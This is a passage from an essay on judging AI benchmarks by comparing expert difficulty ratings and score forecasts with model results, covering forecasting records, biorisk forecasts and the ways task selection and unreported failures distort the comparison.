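*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) is close to the design a difficulty check needs. It has 769 multiple-choice questions from university courses on quantum mechanics, optics and related subjects. While building the set, three of its authors, all researchers in quantum science, rated each question from 1 (the answer is immediate) to 5 (the solution is hard to identify), and the median rating became the question's difficulty level. They could skip questions outside their expertise. They separately rated how much training a reader would need to understand each question.

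Average accuracy across 48 model set-ups fell moderately as the difficulty level rose, but accuracy at levels 2 and 3 didn't differ significantly. Minami and colleagues suggest that something other than difficulty causes the errors on these questions. But the ratings may just be too coarse. They varied little, with most questions at level 2 or 3 and none at level 5. Nobody measured how well people do on the questions, so it's unclear whether level 3 is harder than level 2 for physicists.

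The experts rated one question level 2, but models answered it correctly only 29% of the time on average. It asks whether two measurements of angular momentum form a complete set, meaning that together they uniquely identify a quantum state. The answer key says yes. One model answered no and gave a counterexample that doesn't work. But the version Minami and colleagues print doesn't specify whether the particle can also move towards or away from the centre. If it can, the two measurements are not enough and "no" is correct. This may be another case where an easy rating and a low solve rate point to a flaw in the question.

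Minami and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to rate the questions using the same criteria. It rated them as harder than the experts did and spread its ratings almost evenly over levels 2 to 4. Zhou and colleagues got much better ratings from GPT-4o with their more detailed scales.

### Predicting the results of experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is closer to research. In each of its 405 tasks, a model reads a description of a real experiment in physics, chemistry or biology and predicts the outcome. The experiments come from papers published after March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data, and the models couldn't search the web. The 15 models tested scored between 14% and 26%.

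A separate group of experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields and scored about 20%. They also rated each task from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for feasibility, which is how well someone could predict the outcome without running the experiment. Unlike question writers, these experts didn't know the answers when they rated the tasks.

The experts' ratings predicted their own results very well, with accuracy rising from about 5% on the tasks they considered least feasible to about 80% on the most feasible. Models also did better on tasks the experts rated as easier or more feasible, but the models' own ratings had no consistent relation to their accuracy. This is good evidence that specialists can recognise which questions a model is likely to get right, even when they get most of the questions wrong themselves.

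The evidence has some limits. Experts scored about 20% overall and at least 5% at every level, so at most a fifth of their answers can have been in the group where they scored 80%. The question format may also explain part of the pattern, because models generally did worst on questions that required a number, and experts may have rated those as harder. Sehwag and colleagues don't say whether the experts gave their ratings before the models ran, although the experts saw only the tasks. Feasibility also differs from difficulty, because failing to predict the result of an experiment that could easily have gone either way doesn't show a lack of ability.

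### Textbook labels and education levels

Textbooks offer difficulty ratings made for students, not AI. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* used the ratings in a standard textbook by Halliday and colleagues and found that accuracy fell as rated difficulty rose. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 96% of the text-only problems but 79% of those with images. If harder problems more often have diagrams, trouble with images could explain some of the decline. Comparing difficulty levels within the text-only problems would be a fairer test, although o4-mini makes few mistakes on them.

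Other benchmarks label questions by stage of education. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) has five levels, from easy undergraduate problems to research, with 11 of its 57 problems at the top level. These labels are simple to assign, but they combine how advanced the knowledge is with how hard it is to use. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of ordinary high-school problems, 72% of high-school olympiad problems and 52% of university-level problems for physics students. Labeling both high-school sets "high school" would hide the 16-point gap between them.

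### Expert judgment first or model failure first

Expert judgment is a much better starting point for testing whether a score reflects an ability. Experts make predictions that the results can contradict, and their judgment doesn't exclude easy questions, where failures are most revealing. Failures caused by faulty questions didn't stand out on Humanity's Last Exam or FrontierMath, because every question was supposed to be hard.

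Keeping only the questions that models fail serves a different purpose, to leave room for scores to rise. This works well at first. Humanity's Last Exam still separated models long after they had mastered easier tests, whereas the strongest models get few questions wrong on a set of course questions like QuantumBench.

A benchmark could use both methods if contributors rated each question before the software tried it on any model. The order matters because contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could see how the models answered, and the organisers encouraged them to change a question when a model got the right answer through faulty reasoning. The new benchmark's organisers would also need to keep the rejected questions and their ratings, since the published version of Humanity's Last Exam leaves out the questions the models solved.

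Asking for a difficulty rating would add very little to the work of building a science benchmark. SciPredict took 7,380 hours of expert work, or about 18 hours per task. Having two specialists solve each accepted question without seeing the answer, as GPQA's checkers did for the Diamond questions, would add more work than a rating, but it would probably have caught many of the wrong answer keys.

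## Can forecasts of benchmark scores serve as a check?

Few people record predictions of how hard each question in a benchmark will be for a model, but many have predicted the best model's overall score by a certain date. These forecasts are easy to collect, and some go back to 2021. They are a much weaker check than difficulty forecasts for single questions because they cover only the overall score.

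A score forecast also combines beliefs about how hard the questions are, how fast AI seems to be improving, and whether the test measures what it is supposed to. Suppose a biologist thinks a written test requires laboratory judgment and predicts that AI will match top virologists on it in 2032. If a model can pass by recalling published protocols, AI will match the virologists earlier than predicted. This could happen even if the biologist was right about how slowly AI's laboratory judgment is improving, so the date alone doesn't show which belief was wrong.

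People can also agree about future scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AI to transform the world fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who thinks it will take decades. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards that kind of AI, so checking whether scores rise as forecast won't settle their disagreement.

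### The record since 2021

In August 2021, a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, the group's own set of competition math problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The entrants were forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. They predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by 30 June 2022, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The actual scores were 50.3% on MATH and about 68% on MMLU. The forecasters hadn't expected MATH to pass 50% until 2025.

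A forecast for a single date can look very good or very bad by chance. The record MATH score, for example, appeared on the day the question closed. Until then the best score had been about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews a larger contest, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and experts in fields such as AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. One was when AI would win a gold medal at the IMO, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and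 QuALITY, a reading test.

These forecasters weren't too cautious about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be and carbon capture to grow faster than it did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The survey included five benchmarks.

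| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and this helped some of the forecasters. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and missed badly only on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on such a test, so their forecasts were partly about what companies would publish.

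The same people did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-o)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For the IMO gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84.

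Both scores are terrible, but one event is a poor basis for judging a forecaster. If the same two groups gave the same probabilities to other events that didn't happen, the superforecasters would score slightly better on each one (0.0005 against 0.007). After 18 such events, they would have the better total despite their larger error on the IMO. The tournament included many unlikely events that didn't happen, which may help explain why the two groups had nearly identical accuracy overall.

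The Brier score can also show how forecasting a total differs from forecasting individual items. If the teachers in the invented example give the model an 80% chance of solving each of the four easiest algebra problems and a 10% chance of solving each of the other six, their probabilities add up to 3.8 problems out of ten, a forecast score of 38%.

| Problems the model solves | Actual score | Average Brier score of the item forecasts |
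|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 40% | 0.02 |
| 2, 5, 7 and 10 | 40% | 0.44 |

The score forecast is off by only two points in both cases. The item forecasts are excellent in the first case, but in the second they are worse than giving every problem a 40% chance, which would have a Brier score of 0.24. An evaluator who had asked only for the total score would have missed the poor item forecasts in the second case.

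### What an early score can mean

If a model reaches a score years earlier than forecast, AI may be improving faster than the forecasters thought, or the test may be easier than it looks. A good way to tell these apart is to look at other tests of the same ability, especially ones that don't share the first test's weaknesses.

For MATH, that evidence points mainly to faster progress. The problems were public, so models could have scored higher because they had seen similar ones. But AI then won IMO gold on new problems, also much earlier than most forecasters had expected. That would have been unlikely if the high MATH scores had come only from a flaw in the test.

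Steinhardt's contest also covered adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model can recognise images altered to fool it. Scores on that benchmark rose a little more slowly than the forecasters predicted, so a single mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress can't explain why they underestimated progress in mathematics.

Forecasts are more useful as a check when forecasters write down their reasons. Before predicting MATH scores for June 2023, Steinhardt listed the improvements that might raise them and how much each might add. The best score reached 69.6%, close to the middle of his range. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. That was a mistake about how AI improves and doesn't suggest a problem with the test.

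The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made a different mistake. In their first round of forecasts, they thought a score above 55% on MATH in 2024 was very unlikely, because they had missed the news that a model had just scored 50%. The error came from their outdated idea of what AI could do, not from any change in the difficulty of the problems.

Whether the forecasters underestimated progress on MATH depends partly on which skill the test is supposed to measure, and so on which tools its rules allow. A reader of Steinhardt's second review pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. Another replied that the forecasting question ruled out calculators, since many contest problems become far easier when a program can try a thousand possible answers.

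A benchmark score that matches its forecast doesn't prove that the benchmark is sound. The median forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than one point, but Epoch AI later found errors in 43% of the problems in the benchmark's three main tiers. Such errors lower both old and new scores, so forecasters can extrapolate the trend correctly without knowing about them.

Results on individual problems are more informative than the date a score is reached. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once. Epoch AI projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026 and proposed checking where any gain came from. If models only became more reliable on problems that some model had already solved, the score could not rise above 57%. A score of 70% would include at least 13 points from problems no model had solved before, which would be better evidence of new ability.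 The evaluator would also have to use the same answer keys throughout, because correcting a key can make a problem look newly solved.

### The virology forecast

The most striking miss was on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this after 2030. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

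Part of the error may have come from overestimating human experts. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, compared with 43.8% for o3. Anyone who expected top virologists to answer most of the questions correctly would have predicted parity far too late, even if they had forecast AI's score perfectly.

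The respondents had probably also underestimated the AI of the time. SecureBio, which helped create the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that the first model to beat the median virologist came out in February 2024, more than a year before o3 matched the top team.

The third possibility is that a high score on the test requires less practical ability than it seems to. A randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), provides some relevant evidence. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models. Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, or about four people against five.

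Forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. With so few successes, the AI group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, well below the 27% forecast.

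The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them are uncertain. Still, the virologists' high forecast for novices without AI fits experts' usual tendency to underestimate how hard their work is for beginners.

One panel underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, and another overestimated how much AI would help people do virology. These findings are compatible because the test gives the model a clear description of a problem that experts have already identified, whereas a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it properly and then carry out the advice by hand. The test may be a good measure of troubleshooting knowledge but a poor guide to whether a beginner could produce a virus. SecureBio itself, in *2025 in Review*, calls the link between benchmark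 scores and real-world risk an open question.

Epoch AI, however, concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. In the survey for 2025, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. A company's rating of its own models is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the trial tested models from mid-2025, and later ones may be more useful.

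### Romik's prediction and the Riemann hypothesis

Some forecasts are about which kinds of task AI will manage, so they are closer to difficulty forecasts. In July 2026, for example, Romik predicted in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that for at least a year AI's breakthrough proofs would be "fairly short" and would mostly involve counterexamples or rare mathematical objects.

OpenAI's October proof about the Riemann zeta function had already contradicted Romik. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a far longer proof, of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day. The version in ordinary mathematical prose runs to about 60,000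 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge thinks most of that is unnecessary, but even 1% of it would be 600 pages, which is too long to fit Romik's description of "fairly short".

The October results are a cleaner test of what AI can do with little help. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas OpenAI's model produced most of its results from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Human experts have also worked through the October proof about the zeta function, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

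Romik's mistake is informative about the benchmark as well as about AI. He had pointed out that its format favours counterexamples. The benchmark could have included the problem of disproving the Riemann hypothesis, but not that of proving it. If AI could produce only short proofs and counterexamples, a high score would exaggerate its mathematical ability. The autumn's long general proofs make that worry less serious.

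Forecasts of the date were also far off. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the forecasting site Metaculus had put a proof at around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Forecasters had probably misjudged AI. The early date can't be due to a leaked solution or a wrong answer key, since nobody had a solution and a computer checked every step. The problem may have been easier than it looked, but mathematicians had failed to solve it for more than 150 years.

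Romik didn't give probabilities, so his failed prediction has no Brier score, and a vaguer prediction might have been hard to judge. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* gives an example. In January 2026 its author predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author later decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but after looking more closely found the outcome more ambiguous.

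### Conditional questions

Forecasters can judge the link between a test and an ability directly by answering a conditional question. They estimate how likely a model is to do some useful task if it reaches a certain score, and how likely if it doesn't. The difference between the two estimates shows how informative they think the score is about that ability.

Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to beat the top team on the virology test in 2027. They then estimate the chance that, in a trial, novices with AI will complete laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices without it.

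| | If AI beats the team | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A forecaster who trusts the test | 60% | 10% |
| A forecaster who doubts it | 15% | 10% |

The two forecasters predict the same scores but disagree sharply about what the test measures. If AI beats the team on the test but the trial finds no corresponding gain, the forecaster who believes in the test gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the one who doubts it gets 0.02, where lower is better. Several such trials could settle the disagreement, though one would not.

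Most published examples are forecasts of something much harder to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist at 0.1%, rising to perhaps 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also did well in a study of operational risk. These estimates may be useful for policy, but they barely test the evaluations, because even if the risk were 1.5%, there would be a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic in a given year.

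Forecasters may not stick to their conditional answers either. AI had met the condition on the virology test by April 2025, so the experts' answers implied a risk of about 1.5% for 2028. Some months later, Parry and colleagues asked their own panel about a very similar outbreak in 2028, and the median estimate was 0.3%. The panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score. But the gap is large enough that researchers should ask the same people again once a condition is met.

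Conditional answers can also overstate how informative a test is. A forecaster who learns that a model has reached a high score in 2027 will conclude that AI is advancing quickly and expect models to be better at almost everything. After the Riemann proof, for example, a prediction market's odds that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 jumped from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. To isolate what one test adds, the question could compare two models with similar scores on other benchmarks but very different scores on this one.

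The task should be one that researchers can measure soon, and people who trust the benchmark should predict a different result from people who doubt it. The two sides could look for such a task together, as in an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute. That project brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and they searched for the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds.

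A repeat of Active Site's trial would be a good choice, and forecasts for it already exist. After seeing the first results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the three tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Nobody has yet linked those forecasts to scores on the virology test, though doing so would take only one more survey question.

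## How does the choice of tasks distort the comparison?

Evaluators can compare forecasts with results only on the tasks in the evaluation. Many common ways of choosing tasks depend on how models or people have already done on them, or on how easy the answers are to grade. The resulting distortions, called selection effects, can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't and make good forecasts look bad.

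### Keeping only the items a model failed

Developers who want a hard benchmark often test each item on a model and discard the ones it solves. Humanity's Last Exam used several models for this. But a model fails some items by chance, and it will solve some of those on another attempt.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 items and a 5% chance of solving each of another 500, and attempts every item once. On average, it fails 250 of the first group and 475 of the second. The developer keeps only those 725 items, so the model's score on them starts at zero. On a second attempt, the same model would solve about 125 from the first group and 24 from the second, or 20.5% in all. A new version with exactly the same ability would therefore appear to have improved from 0% to 20.5%.

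A stricter filter makes this rebound smaller:

| Failures required to keep an item | Items kept | Same model's score on a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 725 | 20.5% |
| 2 | 576 | 14.8% |
| 5 | 403 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 300 | 5.1% |

Requiring ten failures removes nearly all the luck, but it takes many more attempts and leaves almost none of the easier items.

Filtering can also make expert forecasts look worse than they are. Suppose experts rated the first 500 items easy, but the model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average is still 50%. If the filter removes every item the model solves in one attempt, it keeps only about 25 of the items the experts judged correctly and 225 of the ones they misjudged. On a fresh attempt, the model would solve just 18% of the remaining "easy" items.

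The developer can easily correct for the rebound by running the filtering model once more on the remaining items and using that score, 20.5% in the example, as the baseline for later models. Undoing the damage to the forecasts is harder because it requires the discarded items and their ratings. A safer approach is to choose the items without looking at what models can solve. Epoch AI, for example, did not select problems for being difficult for AI when it assembled its collection of open problems. The drawback is that strong models may solve much of the list early, which would shorten the benchmark's useful life.

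### A narrow range of difficulty

A benchmark made up only of hard items weakens the correlation between ratings and results even if experts, not models, chose the items. If *r* is the correlation in the full set, and *u* is the spread of ratings among the items kept, divided by their spread in the full set, the correlation among the items kept is

$$r_{\text{kept}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

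If the correlation is 0.6 in the full set and a subset has half the spread (standard deviation), the correlation in the subset is 0.3 / √0.73, or about 0.35. It falls because the experts' errors stay the same size while the real differences between items become smaller.

By the same formula, doubling the spread by adding trivial and nearly impossible items would raise the correlation from 0.6 to 0.83. An evaluator who reports a strong correlation should also report the spread of the ratings, or readers can't tell whether the experts forecast well or the items were easy to rank.

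An evaluator who knows the spread in the full set can reverse the calculation:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{kept}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{kept}}^2 + u^2\,(1 - r_{\text{kept}}^2)}}$$

The experts would also have to rate the discarded items, or at least a random sample of them, but nobody would need to run a model on those items. The bigger drawback is that the corrected estimate is less precise. With 100 items, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.51. The correction raises the estimate to 0.6 and widens the interval to about 0.32 to 0.77.

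The correction also assumes that results vary linearly with the ratings, with the same scatter at every rating, and that the developer selected items by their ratings, so it doesn't apply to a set filtered by model failure. Nor does it help when a model fails or solves every item, because the results then have no variation to correlate with the ratings. A random sample from the whole range of difficulty avoids these assumptions, but a strong model will solve most of the easier items, and the evaluator will have paid experts to write and rate questions that provide little information about the model.

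### Tasks a computer can check

Computer grading is cheap and consistent, but it rules out many tasks. Epoch AI's collection of open problems includes only those whose solutions a program can verify, though a random sample of all unsolved mathematics would have been ideal. The included problems usually ask for a specific object or an algorithm. Epoch AI acknowledges that this gives them a "constructive bent" and favours combinatorics and number theory. It also says that AI may be especially well suited to such problems.

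Finding a graph with some property is plausibly easier for a model than proving a general statement, because the model can generate thousands of candidates and test each one, whereas in a proof it may have little indication of whether it is getting closer. Epoch AI warned that an AI company could use a month of supercomputer time on such a search and solve a problem with less insight than the mathematicians expected. An expert who forecast difficulty by imagining a person thinking would then have overestimated the difficulty for the AI, though only on this type of problem.

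A checking program also tends to work for only one of the possible answers. For example, one problem in the collection amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous question about four-dimensional shapes. The program could check a counterexample but not a proof of the conjecture. Epoch AI would credit a proof only after mathematicians had accepted it.

Even checkable answers can be hard to check reliably. Adamczewski and Bloom describe HorizonMath, a set of 101 open problems, some of which ask for an exact formula for a number. The benchmark accepts a formula if it matches the number to high precision, but a formula that matches may still be wrong. An answer that simply writes the number out would also match, so the benchmark needs a language model to reject such answers.

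Adamczewski and Bloom avoided these difficulties by requiring computer-checked proofs in Lean, so they could include any conjecture that can be stated in that language. But 18 of their 68 conjectures had no Lean statement, so they generated the missing statements with an automated system, and Bloom reviewed each one. The scores also depend partly on how well a model writes Lean, which is one reason Epoch AI avoided Lean for the earlier collection.

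Human referees can grade almost anything, including theory-building that has no single right answer. But the First Proof project needed between 78 and 117 reviews for ten problems and four AI systems, and the organisers have to repeat that work for every new system. A reasonable compromise would be to grade by hand a small random sample of the problems that can't be checked automatically, and see whether the forecasts and the models do about as well on those as on the checkable ones.

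### Tasks that people have finished

Many difficulty measurements, such as METR's task times, count only successful attempts. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the most time gave up and are left out of the average.

The effect can be large. In the invented example below, a person has the same chance of solving the task in each hour of work, and anyone who hasn't solved it after eight hours gives up.

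| True average time to solve | People who solve it within 8 hours | Average time of those who do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 86% | 2.7 hours |
| 16 hours | 39% | 3.7 hours |
| 64 hours | 12% | 3.9 hours |

The longest task takes 16 times as long as the shortest but appears to take only 1.4 times as long. Models will fail the longest task far more often than its listed time suggests they should. An evaluator might conclude that models have a special weakness on it, when the fault lies in the human measurement. (METR's estimates for tasks that nobody has timed probably err the other way, as they are likely to be too long. The two errors partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.)

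Failed attempts are informative if somebody records how long each person worked. In the example, the evaluator can divide the total hours, including those spent on failed attempts, by the number of solutions. If 100 people try the 16-hour task, about 39 solve it in an average of 3.7 hours and 61 give up after eight. That is roughly 630 hours for 39 solutions, or 16 hours per solution, which is the correct figure.

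This correction assumes that the people who gave up would have kept the same hourly chance of success. Some of them may have lacked knowledge the task required, and others may have been about to finish. The only way to find out is to give people longer, and skilled people's time is expensive.

Choosing problems that people have already solved has a similar effect. First Proof uses only questions that its contributors had answered with short proofs, which leaves out questions they could not answer and questions that needed long proofs. Models would presumably succeed less often on the full range of questions that come up in these mathematicians' research. Adamczewski and Bloom make the related point that such problems may not be challenging enough for current systems.

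### Failures that nobody reports

The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that most evidence about AI and research mathematics comes from announcements rather than controlled tests. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he writes that "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and how much human help the model had.

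Unreported failures can make success look much more common than it is. Tao (2026) pointed in January to a record kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, which listed failed attempts at open problems along with successful ones. The success rate on Erdős problems at the time was only one or two percent, and the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems. But 2% of more than 600 open problems is still a dozen solutions, so someone who read only the announcements would have seen many successes and no failures.

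When checking difficulty ratings against a model's results, the failures matter as much as the successes. Suppose a model tried 90 problems that experts rated moderate and ten that they rated hard, and solved nine of the moderate problems and one of the hard ones. It solved 10% of each group, so the ratings did not predict its success. Counting only the solved problems could make it seem that the model did better on moderate problems, when it had only tried more of them.

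In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It put the computing cost at under $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a mathematicians' social network, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried around 500, a success rate of 2%. If that is true, and each failure cost as much as a success, the real cost could have been up to $100,000 per solution. But the rumour has no named source, and outsiders shouldn't have to rely on a rumour for such a basic number.

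Reporting every result on a fixed list of problems solves most of this. On Bloom's list of Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra's two solutions within the budget cost $218 and $247. Because Adamczewski and Bloom also reported the 66 failures, they could estimate the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, most of which was spent on attempts that produced no result worth announcing.

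Rules for sharing results can introduce the same bias. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions to its open problems, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. A buyer must notify Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem of any success, but this condition doesn't cover failures. Epoch AI also runs leading models itself, four times on each problem, so the number of attempts is known for those tests.

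### OpenAI's 372 results

OpenAI's October 2026 release was an improvement because it included statistics on the number of problems attempted along with the results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports a total of about 4,000 problems. With 372 results, the success rate was about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals within days of the release, which would lower the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

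The rate applies only to those 4,000 problems. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a chart of results for an unreleased model, apparently the same one, on a selected set of open problems. Its best pass rate was nearly 48% according to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, and 45% according to Leech and colleagues. The model may have had more computing time for the chart, and the two sets of results may count partial solutions differently. But a fivefold gap is hard to explain unless the 4,000 October problems were also much harder or less suited to the model. Without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems, nobody can tell which result is closer to the model's success rate on open problems in general.

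A total also doesn't show which problems the model failed. Consider whether AI is better at finding counterexamples than at writing general proofs, which matters for judging how much a benchmark of checkable problems exaggerates. Counterexamples made up 78 of the 372 results. What that implies depends on how many of the 4,000 problems had a counterexample to find:

| Problems with a counterexample to find | Success rate on those | Success rate on the others |
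|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| 1,200 | 6.5% | 10.5% |

The model is much better at counterexamples in the first case and worse in the second, even though the published results are the same. Expert difficulty ratings have the same problem. Specialists could rate all 372 solved problems, but they couldn't calculate a solve rate for any level of difficulty without knowing how many problems the model failed to solve at that level.

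OpenAI's figure of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking is an average for the results, so it doesn't show how long the model spent on problems it failed. If it spent three hours on some of these and thirty on others, the failures are not equally good evidence of difficulty.

A list of all the problems, with the outcome for each, would fix most of this. Experts could rate a sample instead of all 4,000. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 19 that the model had solved, so it would be better to draw 100 solved and 100 unsolved problems and weight each group by its known total. At ten minutes per problem, the ratings would take about 33 hours, split among several experts because no one could judge problems from every field.

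Publishing the list would cost OpenAI little money but would show competitors and customers where its model fails. *A Modest Proposal* notes that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which OpenAI had consulted about the release, has called for companies to disclose how they achieved their results. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI declined, saying it needs to keep evaluating its internal models. So for now, outsiders can't discover the failures by running the model themselves.

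### Items that come and go

A benchmark's items can also change between one model and the next. Epoch AI retires an open problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the answer. Suppose a model solves five of 50 problems, for a score of 10%, and the benchmark drops those five. A better model that could solve those five and three others would then get a lower score of three out of 45, or 7%.

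Epoch AI avoids this absurdity by not reporting percentage scores for the collection. It can still report that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, but it accepts that the benchmark can't be used to rank models. Difficulty levels also become less meaningful over time. Models tend to solve the easiest problems in a level first, so the remaining ones are harder than is typical for that level, and the difficulty gap between levels may shrink or disappear.

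For the Erdős list, Adamczewski and Bloom propose dropping any conjecture that someone resolved before a new model's training data ends, then comparing all models on the rest. People and models had solved 17 of the 68 by late October, so 51 would remain. For a model that solves about 10% of them, the standard error of its score would rise from 3.6 to 4.2 percentage points, which isn't a serious loss of precision.

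A more serious problem is that the list would again be filtered by model failure, because every conjecture GPT-6 Astra had solved would be gone. Its recorded score on the remaining 51 would be zero, so if a newer model solved two of them, the score would appear to have risen from zero to two. Luck clearly affects results on this list, since GPT-6 Astra needed three attempts to get its single success on each of two conjectures. A fair comparison would give the older model fresh attempts at the 51, which would cost about $15,000 at $300 each and is possible only while its developer still offers the model. A model whose training data ends before August 2026 can be tested on the full list, provided that it can't search the web for the new solutions.

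Faulty items cause less trouble if the evaluators have kept every model's answers. They can then remove those items from all the results, or regrade the answers with a corrected key, and recalculate both old and new scores. The main drawback is that published scores change, so readers need to know which version of the benchmark a score comes from.

When two versions of a benchmark share enough items, item response theory can put scores from both on one scale. The shared items are used to compare the abilities of the two groups of models, and estimates of item difficulty then adjust for the items that differ. This works only if the shared items keep the same relative difficulty from one generation of models to the next. On MMLU, they did so only roughly. That error would accumulate as an evaluator links several versions in a row, so rerunning a few old models on the newest version is a worthwhile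 check.

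## When is a difficulty forecast not independent, and how can it be kept so?

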